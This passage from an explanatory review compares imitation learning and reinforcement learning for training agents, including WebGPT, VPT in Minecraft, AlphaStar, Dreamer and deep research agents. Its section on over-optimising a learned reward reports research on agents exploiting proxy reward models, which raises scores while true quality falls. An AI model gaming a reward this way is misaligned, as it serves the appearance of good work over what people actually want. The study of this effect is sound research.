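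The number of attempts needed to replace RL also depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimated that matching 1,000 steps of RL on writing programs that draw pictures would take about a million attempts. This estimate is extrapolated from far fewer attempts.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model only approximates what people want. An agent that optimises the model's score too strongly finds answers that the model overrates, and their real quality falls.

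Measuring this with human judges would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

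Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the model could optimise against them for longer. At equal proxy scores, Gao and colleagues found that RL initially had a lower gold score than best-of-n but reached a higher peak. Best-of-n might therefore lose its advantage in WebGPT with more optimisation. These experiments used single replies, although the paper mentions visually similar results in WebGPT's environment.

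Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing drift from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A more promising remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current agent and retrain the reward model. By their formula, splitting a run into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final score, if α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up.

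Simply collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality, and p the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every response were relevant (p = 1), WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons would give a logarithm of about 10.4. Divergence above 10.4 nats could not raise the limit, and doubling the logarithm would take about 500 million comparisons. These numbers are only a rough guide to WebGPT because the model treats the quality of each response as independent of the others. However, the predicted slow growth fitted the results well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

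Best-of-n can over-optimise too. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the reward score on school mathematics problems kept rising with the number of attempts, while accuracy peaked and then fell. But Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate under mild conditions. WebGPT's main human evaluations measured win rate, so they may have favoured best-of-n.

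### What WebGPT can tell us about longer tasks

WebGPT shows that imitation can teach a pretrained model to browse competently when people can demonstrate the whole task. The cloned model also helped with a different kind of question, raising GPT-3's accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 58.7% to 69.5%, though only 143 demonstrations used questions from that benchmark.

WebGPT is weaker evidence that agents need little RL. The reward came from a learned model that RL could exploit, so more RL training might have made the answers worse. Checking an answer such as the name of the tramway company avoids this particular problem, and developers trained browsing agents on questions with answers like this in 2025 and 2026.

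The RL run was also small, at 18 PPO iterations of 65,536 steps each, or about 1.2 million steps in total. If browsing and writing all 16 answers took about 100 steps per question, the agent browsed for about 12,000 questions. The team chose when to stop partly by the reward score, so the run's small size is weak evidence of what RL could have achieved with a better reward.

The tasks were also short by today's standards. WebGPT's demonstrations took about 1,500 hours, while demonstrating 6,000 tasks of 16 hours each would take 96,000. Best-of-n selection also becomes less useful on long tasks if good attempts are rare, as they were for the 95% model in the 300-step example. Successes would be rare in RL too, but training on them could make the agent more likely to succeed on the next question, which best-of-n alone would not do.

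## Minecraft from unlabelled video: imitation first, then reinforcement learning

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools in a randomly generated world of blocks. OpenAI published it in June 2022, six months after WebGPT, and the task was hundreds of times longer than WebGPT's. A proficient player needs over 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, or about 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second. The agent was trained first by imitation and then by RL, and it sometimes made a diamond pickaxe. In the paper's experiments, neither method alone produced an agent that did.

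The task is a chain of smaller ones. The player hits a tree until it yields logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe, the player mines cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. With the stone pickaxe, the player mines iron ore, then smelts it in the furnace into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. The agent saw only the screen image and acted through the mouse and keyboard, so it had to drag items around menus with the cursor.

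### Recovering the key presses

The web has a great deal of Minecraft video, but the video doesn't record which keys the player pressed, and imitation learning needs those actions. Paying people to record a comparable amount of play would have cost millions of dollars. Baker and colleagues instead recorded 1,962 hours of play by contractors and used it to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the player's actions from what happens on the screen.

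The inverse dynamics model takes 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicts the key presses and mouse movement at each frame. It uses later frames as well as earlier ones, so if the view swings left in the next frame, it can predict that the player moved the mouse left. An agent that plays the game has a harder problem, because it sees only past frames and has to learn what a player would want to do next. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitation model trained on the same recordings. On play it had not seen, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

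The team found about 270,000 hours of video by searching the web, kept the 70,000 hours that showed the right game mode without logos or other clutter, and labelled every frame with the inverse dynamics model. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough to train that model.

### What imitation reached

OpenAI then trained a policy, the model that chooses the agent's actions, to reproduce the inferred actions. It had 0.5 billion parameters. At each frame t, training minimised

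−log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

where π is the policy's probability for an action, a_t is the inferred action and o_1 to o_t are the frames so far. Thirty passes over the data took about 9 days on 720 V100 GPUs.

The resulting "foundation model" chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and crafted planks. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in 95%, so the team removed idle frames from the training data.

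Further imitation on narrower data improved the agent. Training on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games raised the number of crafting tables it made 2.5-fold, but it learned no new skills. Training on 420 hours of contractors building a simple house raised the number 213-fold, and the agent began to make wooden and then stone tools. A proficient player needs about 2,790 actions (2.3 minutes) to make stone tools, less than an eighth of what a diamond pickaxe takes.

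In this second round of imitation, only the model pretrained on all 70,000 hours of video learned to make stone tools from the house-building data. That model was also about seven times larger than the ones pretrained on less video, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of video.

### Why random play almost never gathers a log

A player facing a tree gets a log by holding down the attack button for three seconds, which for the agent means choosing "attack" in 60 consecutive frames. If it chose "attack" at random with probability 1/2 in each frame, its chance of success would be (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. OpenAI's whole RL run lasted fewer than 2 × 10¹⁰ frames.

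An agent that keeps attacking with 99% probability at each frame gets the log 55% of the time. Imitation can make RL possible without making the agent good at Minecraft, because it only needs to make the first few rewards common enough to learn from, as in the earlier 300-step example.

### The reinforcement learning stage

Baker and colleagues gave the agent 10 minutes, or 12,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe from nothing. That is less than half the time a proficient person usually needs. They rewarded each item along the way:

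| Item | Reward for each | Number rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Plank | 1/20 | 20 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 | 1 of each |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 |
| Iron ore, iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 of each |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit |

The quantities are rough estimates of what a person would gather for the task. Dividing the reward for bulk items by these quantities discouraged the agent from piling up planks when it should have been building a crafting table.

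The RL algorithm was phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that makes extra passes over the collected data to train the critic. To save compute, the team used a smaller policy with 248 million parameters. The run took about 6 days on 80 GPUs, with 56,719 CPUs mostly running the game. The total was 1.3 million episodes and about 14 billion frames according to the paper's main text, or 1.4 million episodes and 16.8 billion frames according to its appendix. Both frame counts amount to more than 20 years of game time.

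Even with partial credit, rewards could be thousands of actions apart. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The rewards could also mislead the agent. The quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down, which leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for its next pickaxe.

Training also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per action. A reward 1,000 actions (50 seconds) away therefore counted for 37% of its value, and one 10,000 actions away for about 0.005%. As a result, the reward for a diamond could have almost no effect on what the agent learned about its opening moves. RL mostly taught it to get from one item to the next, in the order set by the reward table. VPT is therefore good evidence that RL can help a pretrained agent get further in a long task, but weak evidence about rewarding only the final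 result of a very long one.

### Keeping skills the agent has not used yet

The foundation model had seen many players smelt iron, but it never got far enough to do so itself. RL could easily have erased this unused skill while improving the agent's tree-chopping, because the skill earned no reward at that stage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

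L = ρ · KL(π_pretrained, π_current)

Here π_pretrained is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, and π_current is the policy in training. With the KL divergence in this direction, the penalty becomes large when the current policy gives almost no probability to an action the pretrained policy would often take. The coefficient ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, so after about 4,000 iterations it was roughly 0.03. The agent therefore stayed close to human play early in training but could move further away later if that earned more reward.

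The KL penalty also changed how the agent explored. RL developers often reward an agent for acting more randomly, so that it tries new things when it has no reason to prefer any action. In Minecraft, random key presses achieve almost nothing. The KL penalty instead makes an agent with no preference act roughly like a human player, which is far more likely to get it the next item.

Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already obtain before RL. This happened even with the best of the five learning rates the team tried for that run.

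WebGPT's penalty was instead meant to guard against mistakes in a learned reward. Gao and colleagues found that kind of penalty no better than stopping training early, but they tested it on single replies, where the model didn't need to preserve skills for later stages. The penalty probably matters more in long tasks, because an agent may have to keep a skill through much of training before that skill first earns a reward.

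### Where the reinforcement learning started

The same rewards led to very different results depending on the model that OpenAI started from:

| Starting point | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves, but no reliable logs |
| Foundation model | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting |
| Early-game model (foundation model plus imitation of early-game video) | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

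Human players given the same goal got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent found diamonds at least as often as people did, but it went on to make the pickaxe in only about one in eight of those episodes, while most people who found diamonds did so.

The RL run from the foundation model probably stalled because the agent smelted iron too rarely to be rewarded for it, even when it had the ore and a furnace. The successful run was preceded by extra imitation training, which took about 2 days on 16 A100 GPUs, a small fraction of the compute used for RL. With this extra training, RL produced an agent that mined diamonds instead of one that got stuck at the furnace.

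A preliminary comparison by Baker and colleagues suggests that the model that plays best before RL is not always the best starting point for it. The house-building model could already make stone tools, and RL from it initially did better than RL from the early-game model. After 800,000 episodes, the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron, so a short test would have led to the wrong choice of starting point. Each condition in these comparisons was run only once, although the gaps between the three main runs are probably too large to be due to chance.

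### How large the RL share was

Pretraining the 0.5-billion-parameter model took 6,480 GPU-days (720 GPUs for 9 days), and RL took 480 GPU-days, about 7% as much. But RL used the smaller policy, which had half as many parameters and was trained for half as many passes over the video. If pretraining that policy took about a quarter of the compute, or 1,620 GPU-days, RL took about 30% as much as pretraining. Both percentages are rough because the type of GPU used for RL is not public.

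Both also leave out the CPUs. With about 700 CPUs for every GPU, running the game may well have cost more than updating the policy. For agents that act in slow environments, calculating RL's share from GPU time alone can greatly understate its cost.

During RL, the agent played for 194,000 to 233,000 hours, about three times as long as all the video it had imitated. OpenAI could therefore accurately have described the RL stage as a small addition to pretraining or as most of the agent's experience, depending on the measure.

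### Two earlier agents for long games

DeepMind had already combined imitation and RL in AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. By October 2019, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, on the official game server (DeepMind, 2019).

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitation alone made the agent better than 84% of ranked human players, a much stronger result than imitation achieved in Minecraft. One likely reason is that the replays recorded the players' actions, so the researchers didn't have to infer them from video.

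The 12 agents then trained by RL in a league, playing against one another and against frozen earlier versions. Some trained specifically to find the main agents' weaknesses. This was necessary because ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount for longer games. Some agents also earned extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game.

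Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Its training system processed about 50,000 steps per second and used each stretch of play twice, so it trained on about 95 billion distinct steps. At an average of 0.37 seconds per step, this is roughly 1,100 years of play, or about 60 times the length of the human games. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days and above 99.8% of them after 44.

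AlphaStar's developers also penalised it for moving away from the imitation policy. To explain why, Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so RL discourages it from continuing. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft effectively. Human data kept the agent using such strategies long enough to improve at them, and the team found this data critical to good performance.

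OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a team game with similarly long matches, through large-scale RL and without human games (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI had already built a system for one-against-one play. OpenAI Five defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players. This shows that an agent can learn a long and complex game without imitation, but OpenAI had made the problem easier. According to Vinyals and colleagues, its developers designed the rewards by hand, simplified some rules, limited the choice of characters and hard-coded parts of its behaviour. Competition also helps an agent that starts from nothing, because an equally weak opponent gives it a fair chance of winning, whereas chopping down a tree in Minecraft is no easier for a beginner.

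### Diamonds without human data

Seven months after VPT, DeepMind's DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft through RL from scratch (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). It trained for about 9 days on one A100 GPU and played for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours, less than 1% of the experience in VPT's RL stage.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, which predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The agent practises in predicted sequences of about 15 steps, with a critic estimating the rewards beyond them, so it can learn a lot from each hour of real play. The agent got one point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, and all ten training runs found at least one diamond. None of the three standard RL algorithms in the comparison found any.

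This doesn't refute what Baker and colleagues found about RL from scratch, because DreamerV3 had an easier interface. It could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu, and it received a list of everything it was carrying. Hafner and colleagues also changed how the game handles breaking blocks, since an agent that sometimes acts at random would struggle to hold down a key for long enough. This removed a major obstacle to collecting logs, which was having to hold the key for 60 actions. The comparison shows how much the difficulty of RL depends on the interface, as well as on the length of the task.

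DreamerV3 also found diamonds rarely, in 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes by the end of training. VPT found them within 10 minutes in almost 20% of episodes, despite having harder controls.

Although DreamerV3 is described as RL from scratch and had no pretraining, it still relied heavily on unsupervised prediction, using data that the agent had collected itself. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the world model and found that, across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what the agent saw, and much less on predicting rewards.

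### Diamonds without playing the game

Dreamer 4, by contrast, never interacted with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used only the 2,541 hours of contractor play that OpenAI had released with VPT. Training without interaction could matter for robots, where letting a half-trained agent practise may be dangerous.

The team first trained a world model with 2 billion parameters to predict the recorded video. They then taught it to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting a log. Finally, they used RL inside the world model, starting each imagined episode from a recorded moment. This last stage updated only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward.

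Dreamer 4 also penalizes the agent for moving away from the imitation policy, but it reverses the direction of the KL divergence used in VPT. It penalizes actions that are unlikely under the imitation policy, whereas VPT penalized the agent for abandoning actions that the pretrained policy would often take. The change makes sense for an agent that practises inside a world model, since unusual actions could lead to situations that the model predicts badly.

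| Agent | Human play used | Own play in the game | Controls | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT after RL | 70,000 hours of web video, with 1,962 labelled hours to infer the actions | 194,000 hours or more | Mouse and keyboard | Almost 20%, in 10 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | Simplified | 0.4%, in 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | Mouse and keyboard | 0.7%, in 60 minutes |

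Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model pretrained on text and images, did so in 11% after learning to imitate the same contractors. Even before any RL, imitation training worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3, so learning to predict Minecraft video was better preparation for playing than much broader pretraining. RL in imagination then helped most at the hardest stages, as RL had in VPT.

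Hafner and colleagues claim that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's imitation agent with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected, but OpenAI trained its policy on only 70,000 of them, so the ratio is closer to 28. Dreamer 4's world model also needed few recorded actions. When the team trained it on all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well by one measure as it did with all the actions, and 85% as well by the other. VPT's inverse dynamics model had needed about as many hours of video with recorded actions.

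Practice in the real game still seems to have helped a great deal. VPT's RL agent found diamonds almost 30 times as often as Dreamer 4, in a sixth of the time. Part of the gap may come from Dreamer 4's world model, which has less than ten seconds of context and sometimes gets the agent's inventory wrong. During the test, a fixed list also specified which item Dreamer 4 should get next, so its diamonds show that it could carry out each stage of a 24,000-action task, but not that it had learned to put the stages in order.

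## Deep research agents: browsing trained end to end

A deep research agent searches and reads the web over many steps, then writes a short answer or a report with sources. OpenAI released its deep research agent in February 2025, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI followed with Kimi-Researcher in June. WebGPT had learned to browse mostly from demonstrations, but both companies credit RL on whole browsing tasks for their agents' abilities. In 2026, a mostly academic team came close to these agents' scores on two tests using imitation alone. Whether these results conflict depends on what the starting scores measured and on how the model the team imitated had learned to search.

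### How Kimi-Researcher works

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a single model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model receives a state and writes some reasoning and then an action. The first state contains the instructions, a list of tools and the user's question. If the action is a tool call, the harness carries it out, and a context manager combines the old state, the reasoning and the result into the next state. If the action is to finish, the episode ends. The agent takes 23 steps on an average task and explores more than 200 URLs.

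It can use a parallel search tool, a text-based browser and a tool for running code. On the tramway question, the agent might search for several bidders at once, open the most promising article, and use code to check a list of names against a company register. No human-written plan sets the order of these steps.

Moonshot AI generated questions with known answers, so it didn't need a learned reward model as WebGPT had. It designed some questions to be impossible or much slower to solve without a particular tool, which teaches the agent when to use that tool. Others require more reasoning. An automated pipeline wrote the questions, extracted the answers and removed pairs that were ambiguous, wrong or too easy. It judged difficulty from the results of repeated attempts at each question.

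### A reward that favours short solutions

Moonshot AI trained the model mainly with REINFORCE and an outcome reward. The web keeps changing during training, and the company wanted a reward that would express the same preference throughout. It also adjusted the reward of correct episodes for length. Step i of an episode with T steps earns

r × γ^(T−i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With r = 1 and γ = 0.95, the first action of a correct 5-step episode earns 0.95⁴, or 0.81. The first action of a correct 20-step episode earns 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38. The last action earns the full point in both cases. Training therefore strengthens the opening moves of short solutions more than those of long ones.

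A small γ could make the agent less thorough. Suppose a quick approach takes 5 steps and succeeds 30% of the time, while a careful one takes 20 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. At γ = 0.95, the average reward for the first step is 0.24 with the quick approach and 0.23 with the careful one, so training would slightly favour the approach that succeeds half as often. At γ = 0.99, the averages are 0.29 and 0.50, so training would strongly favour the careful approach. Long tasks need a γ close to 1, but Moonshot AI does not give the value it used.

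### Keeping a long episode in view

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once, and web pages fill it quickly. Moonshot AI found that an agent that keeps everything can run out of room within 10 iterations of the loop. The company's context manager lets the model keep important information and discard documents it no longer needs, which extended a single episode to more than 50 iterations. In an early experiment, a model trained with context management used 30% more iterations than one trained without it and performed better, though the company does not say how much better.

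*SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem differently, by giving two of its agents a tool that replaces the record so far with notes the agent writes itself. When the record approaches a set length, the harness rejects every other tool call until the agent uses this one. Writing the notes is one of the agent's actions, so the reward at the end of the episode trains it too.

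In *Search More, Think Less*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) organised the context around a plan. Their agent revises a list of subtasks every five steps. If the record reaches 128,000 tokens before the agent has an answer, the agent revises the list once more, and the harness deletes everything before that revision.

Each method can lose something useful. If the tramway agent discards a merger notice at step 12 and needs it at step 40, it has to find the notice again. RL can teach an agent to choose better what to keep, but a good context manager also helps an agent without that training. A change in score after RL is therefore hard to interpret unless the harness stayed the same.

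### What the rise from 8.6% to 26.9% measures

Moonshot AI's main result comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions on over 100 subjects. Its model rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, a gain the company credits "almost entirely" to end-to-end RL. Given four attempts per question, the trained agent got 40.2% right at least once.

Moonshot AI does not say which tools or harness the model had when it scored 8.6%. Models without tools scored about the same at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists its reasoning model o1 at 9.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 9.4%. If Moonshot AI also measured its starting score without tools, the 18-point gain includes whatever the tools would have added without any training. However, the low score does not prove that the model had no tools, because Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than o1 or DeepSeek-R1, scored 8.8% with search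 and code in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

Later models from Moonshot AI suggest how much tools can matter on this exam. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports that the model scored 30.1% without tools and 50.2% with them. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 22.3% without tools in an independent measurement and 44.9% with tools according to Moonshot AI. Both gaps are larger than Kimi-Researcher's whole gain. But these models could already use tools well, and part of each gap comes from that skill, which RL on browsing tasks is supposed to teach. A model not trained to use tools would probably gain less from a browser.

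To measure the gain from RL, one could run the starting model in Kimi-Researcher's final harness and subtract its score from 26.9%. Subtracting the starting model's score without tools from its score in the harness would give the gain from the tools and harness. Running the trained agent without tools would show whether RL had also improved its reasoning. Moonshot AI said in 2025 that it planned to release both the base and trained models, which would let others make these comparisons.

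The starting model may also have already been trained with RL. Nguyen and colleagues list it as Kimi k1.5 or K2, and k1.5 was a reasoning model that Moonshot AI had trained with RL. If the starting model was k1.5, the 18 points would be the gain from a second round of RL, on browsing.

Moonshot AI reports only the effect of the RL, which is one of the four ways to measure how much an agent received. It does not give the number of episodes or updates, the compute, or the success rates needed to estimate how much information the rewards conveyed. The run could have used 1% or 50% as much compute as pretraining. Kimi-Researcher is good evidence that RL on browsing tasks can be part of training a successful agent, but it cannot show how much RL was needed.

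The exam is also an imperfect test of long-horizon work. Nguyen and colleagues class it as a test of reasoning, and many of its questions need knowledge or calculation more than a long search. Some answers are also online. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that this could affect up to 3.4% of the questions, far too few to explain Kimi-Researcher's gain. They block websites that might contain answers. Among the agents they compared, only OpenAI's had a stated precaution of this kind.

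Later models have scored well above Kimi-Researcher's 26.9%. In Moonshot AI's comparison for Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 45.5% with them, and Kimi K2.5 scored 50.2%. Newer models have come out since, so the current record may be higher. Because a model can now beat Kimi-Researcher's score without opening a browser, the exam is even less useful for measuring browsing skill.

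### What OpenAI disclosed about deep research

OpenAI trained an early version of its reasoning model o3 with RL on browsing and reasoning tasks. The resulting agent works for 5 to 30 minutes on a request. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with a browser and Python, almost the same score that Kimi-Researcher got four months later.

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company built new datasets of browsing tasks for training, some with a known answer and others open-ended. A reasoning model graded the agent's responses against the known answer or a rubric listing the criteria for a good report. OpenAI credits RL on these tasks with teaching the agent to search, click, scroll, read files and use Python.

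Lambert's analysis left open whether OpenAI had rewarded whole research tasks. The description of the grading suggests that it had. Lambert could still be partly right, because a reward for the whole task may improve the agent mainly by making individual steps more reliable.

OpenAI's evidence has the same weakness as Moonshot AI's. The other models in OpenAI's table had no browser, and neither document gives the score of the original o3 with deep research's tools. The gap between o1's 9.1% and deep research's 26.6% therefore combines the effects of a stronger base model, new tools and RL on browsing. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of episodes or the compute.

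### The case against hand-built workflows

The usual alternative in early 2025 was a workflow, in which a developer defines a graph of operations and calls a language model for some of them. One call might write search queries, another summarise pages, and a third check the draft. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who lead the deep research product, explain why they rejected this approach.

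Tobin had built workflow agents at a start-up. Working prototypes came together quickly, but the agents failed in real use because nobody could foresee every situation and draw a branch for it. The models were also making decisions that nobody had trained them to make. He argues more broadly that machine learning gives you what you optimise for, so it is better to train directly for the result than to connect models trained for something else. Fulford adds that a research agent has to change strategy in response to what it finds, and those changes can't be scripted in advance.

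Fulford still recommends workflows for specific and predictable processes, and Tobin would put strict rules, such as a ban on touching a certain database, in ordinary code. Fulford also says that much of deep research's analytical ability comes from o3 itself.

They argue from experience building agents and offer no controlled comparison. They are also arguing for letting one trained model make all the decisions, which is a separate issue from whether that model should learn by RL or imitation. A developer could record complete research sessions and train a model to imitate every decision in them, without a graph or RL.

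Moonshot AI adds two arguments against imitation: good demonstrations of long tasks in a changing environment are hard to obtain, and a model trained on them generalises poorly when the tools change. The first objection was strong when people had to produce the demonstrations, but it weakened once other models could produce them.

### Separating the harness from the training

Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce provide the comparison that Moonshot AI and OpenAI left out. They applied RL to three open models that could already reason, and for two of them they measured the effect of the harness before RL. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several sources, and on Humanity's Last Exam.

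| Model and test | Standard harness | New harness | New harness and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 52.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| QwQ-32B, FRAMES | 58.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3 | 13.9 | 16.2 |

These models' reasoning deteriorated after the first turn of a conversation, perhaps because their developers had trained them mostly on problems that needed only one reply. The main change to the harness was therefore to put the question and all earlier tool results into one message and leave out the earlier reasoning, so that every step looks like the start of a new problem.

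On FRAMES, the finished agent scored 14 points higher than QwQ-32B in its standard harness, but RL contributed only 4 of those points, less than the harness did. On Humanity's Last Exam, RL contributed more than the harness, but its gains of 2 to 3 points were much smaller than the 18 that Moonshot AI reported for Kimi-Researcher. Kimi-Researcher may have had a better base model or far more RL, or its starting score may have come from a weaker set-up.

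The third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on the exam, compared with the 17.3% OpenAI had reported. The breakdown doesn't cover this model, so some of the 11-point difference may come from the harness. Even before RL, it used tools much more readily than the other two models, which often tried to answer by reasoning alone. As in Minecraft, the same kind of RL seems to have achieved more when it started from a model that already showed the right behaviour.

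Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made the training tasks hard. OpenAI's deep research agent answered less than 65% of their short questions correctly, and another OpenAI model needed up to 50 tool calls for a single question. They also removed the links from web pages, so the agent could find new pages only by searching. They think an agent has too little to learn when its tools make information too easy to extract.

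Episode length caused trouble here too. Every step of an episode received the same reward, so a 40-step episode had eight times as many steps influencing the update as a 5-step one. In a run without a correction, the 8-billion-parameter agent made more and more tool calls, many of them identical, while its exam score collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divided each step's advantage, which measures how much better than expected the episode went, by the number of steps T:

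A = (r − mean) / (std × T)

As in GRPO, each episode's reward is compared with those of other attempts at the same question. Long and short episodes have equal total weight if their rewards are equally far from the average. Moonshot AI's formula goes further by giving the early steps of a short correct episode a larger reward than those of a long one.

### OpenResearcher: a large gain from imitation alone

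*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) trained a browsing agent without RL. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, attempted about 6,000 difficult questions many times each and produced more than 97,000 usable transcripts, some with over 100 tool calls. The team kept the roughly 55,000 that ended in a correct answer and trained a version of NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-3-Nano to reproduce them. Training took about 8 hours on 8 H100 GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours.

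GPT-OSS-120B did this work offline, searching a stored collection of 15 million web pages plus 10,000 documents the team had added because they contained evidence for the answers. The team had found these documents by searching for each question together with its answer, but GPT-OSS-120B did not see the answers. Using an offline collection avoids a fee for every search, and including the evidence means that attempts rarely fail because it is missing.

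| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano with tools | OpenResearcher |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (stored documents) | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| BrowseComp (live web) | 10.6% | 26.3% |
| GAIA (live web) | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| xbench-DeepSearch (live web) | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The gain of 34 points on BrowseComp-Plus probably overstates the agent's improvement, because the test resembles the training environment. Both use a fixed collection of documents and the same model for ranking search results. On the live web, which the agent had never searched in training, the gains were smaller but still substantial, at 10 to 16 points. This counts against Moonshot AI's claim that imitation generalises poorly to new tools, but only weakly, because the new search engine did much the same job as the old one.

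Li and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Nemotron-3-Nano, but the baseline scores in the middle column appear to belong to the finished model, which NVIDIA had trained further. The table therefore compares two ways of training the same pretrained model. The gain over the pretrained version would probably be larger.

Surveys of the field tend to give imitation a modest role. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes it as an effective way to start training that teaches the format of tool calls and basic patterns of step-by-step reasoning. OpenResearcher's scores suggest that imitation can do more. The agent scored 65% on xbench-DeepSearch, close to the 69% that Moonshot AI reported for Kimi-Researcher, and 64.1% on GAIA, close to deep research's 67.4%. The agents differ in base model and date, so these comparisons can't rank the training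 methods, but they show that imitation can produce a competent browsing agent very cheaply.

### Imitation followed by a short RL run

*Search More, Think Less*, by Chen and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO, combines the two methods. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on transcripts from DeepSeek-V3.2 for questions with a definite answer, and from GPT-5 for open-ended reports. When several attempts at a question succeeded, they kept only the shortest. They then ran 60 steps of RL with an outcome reward.

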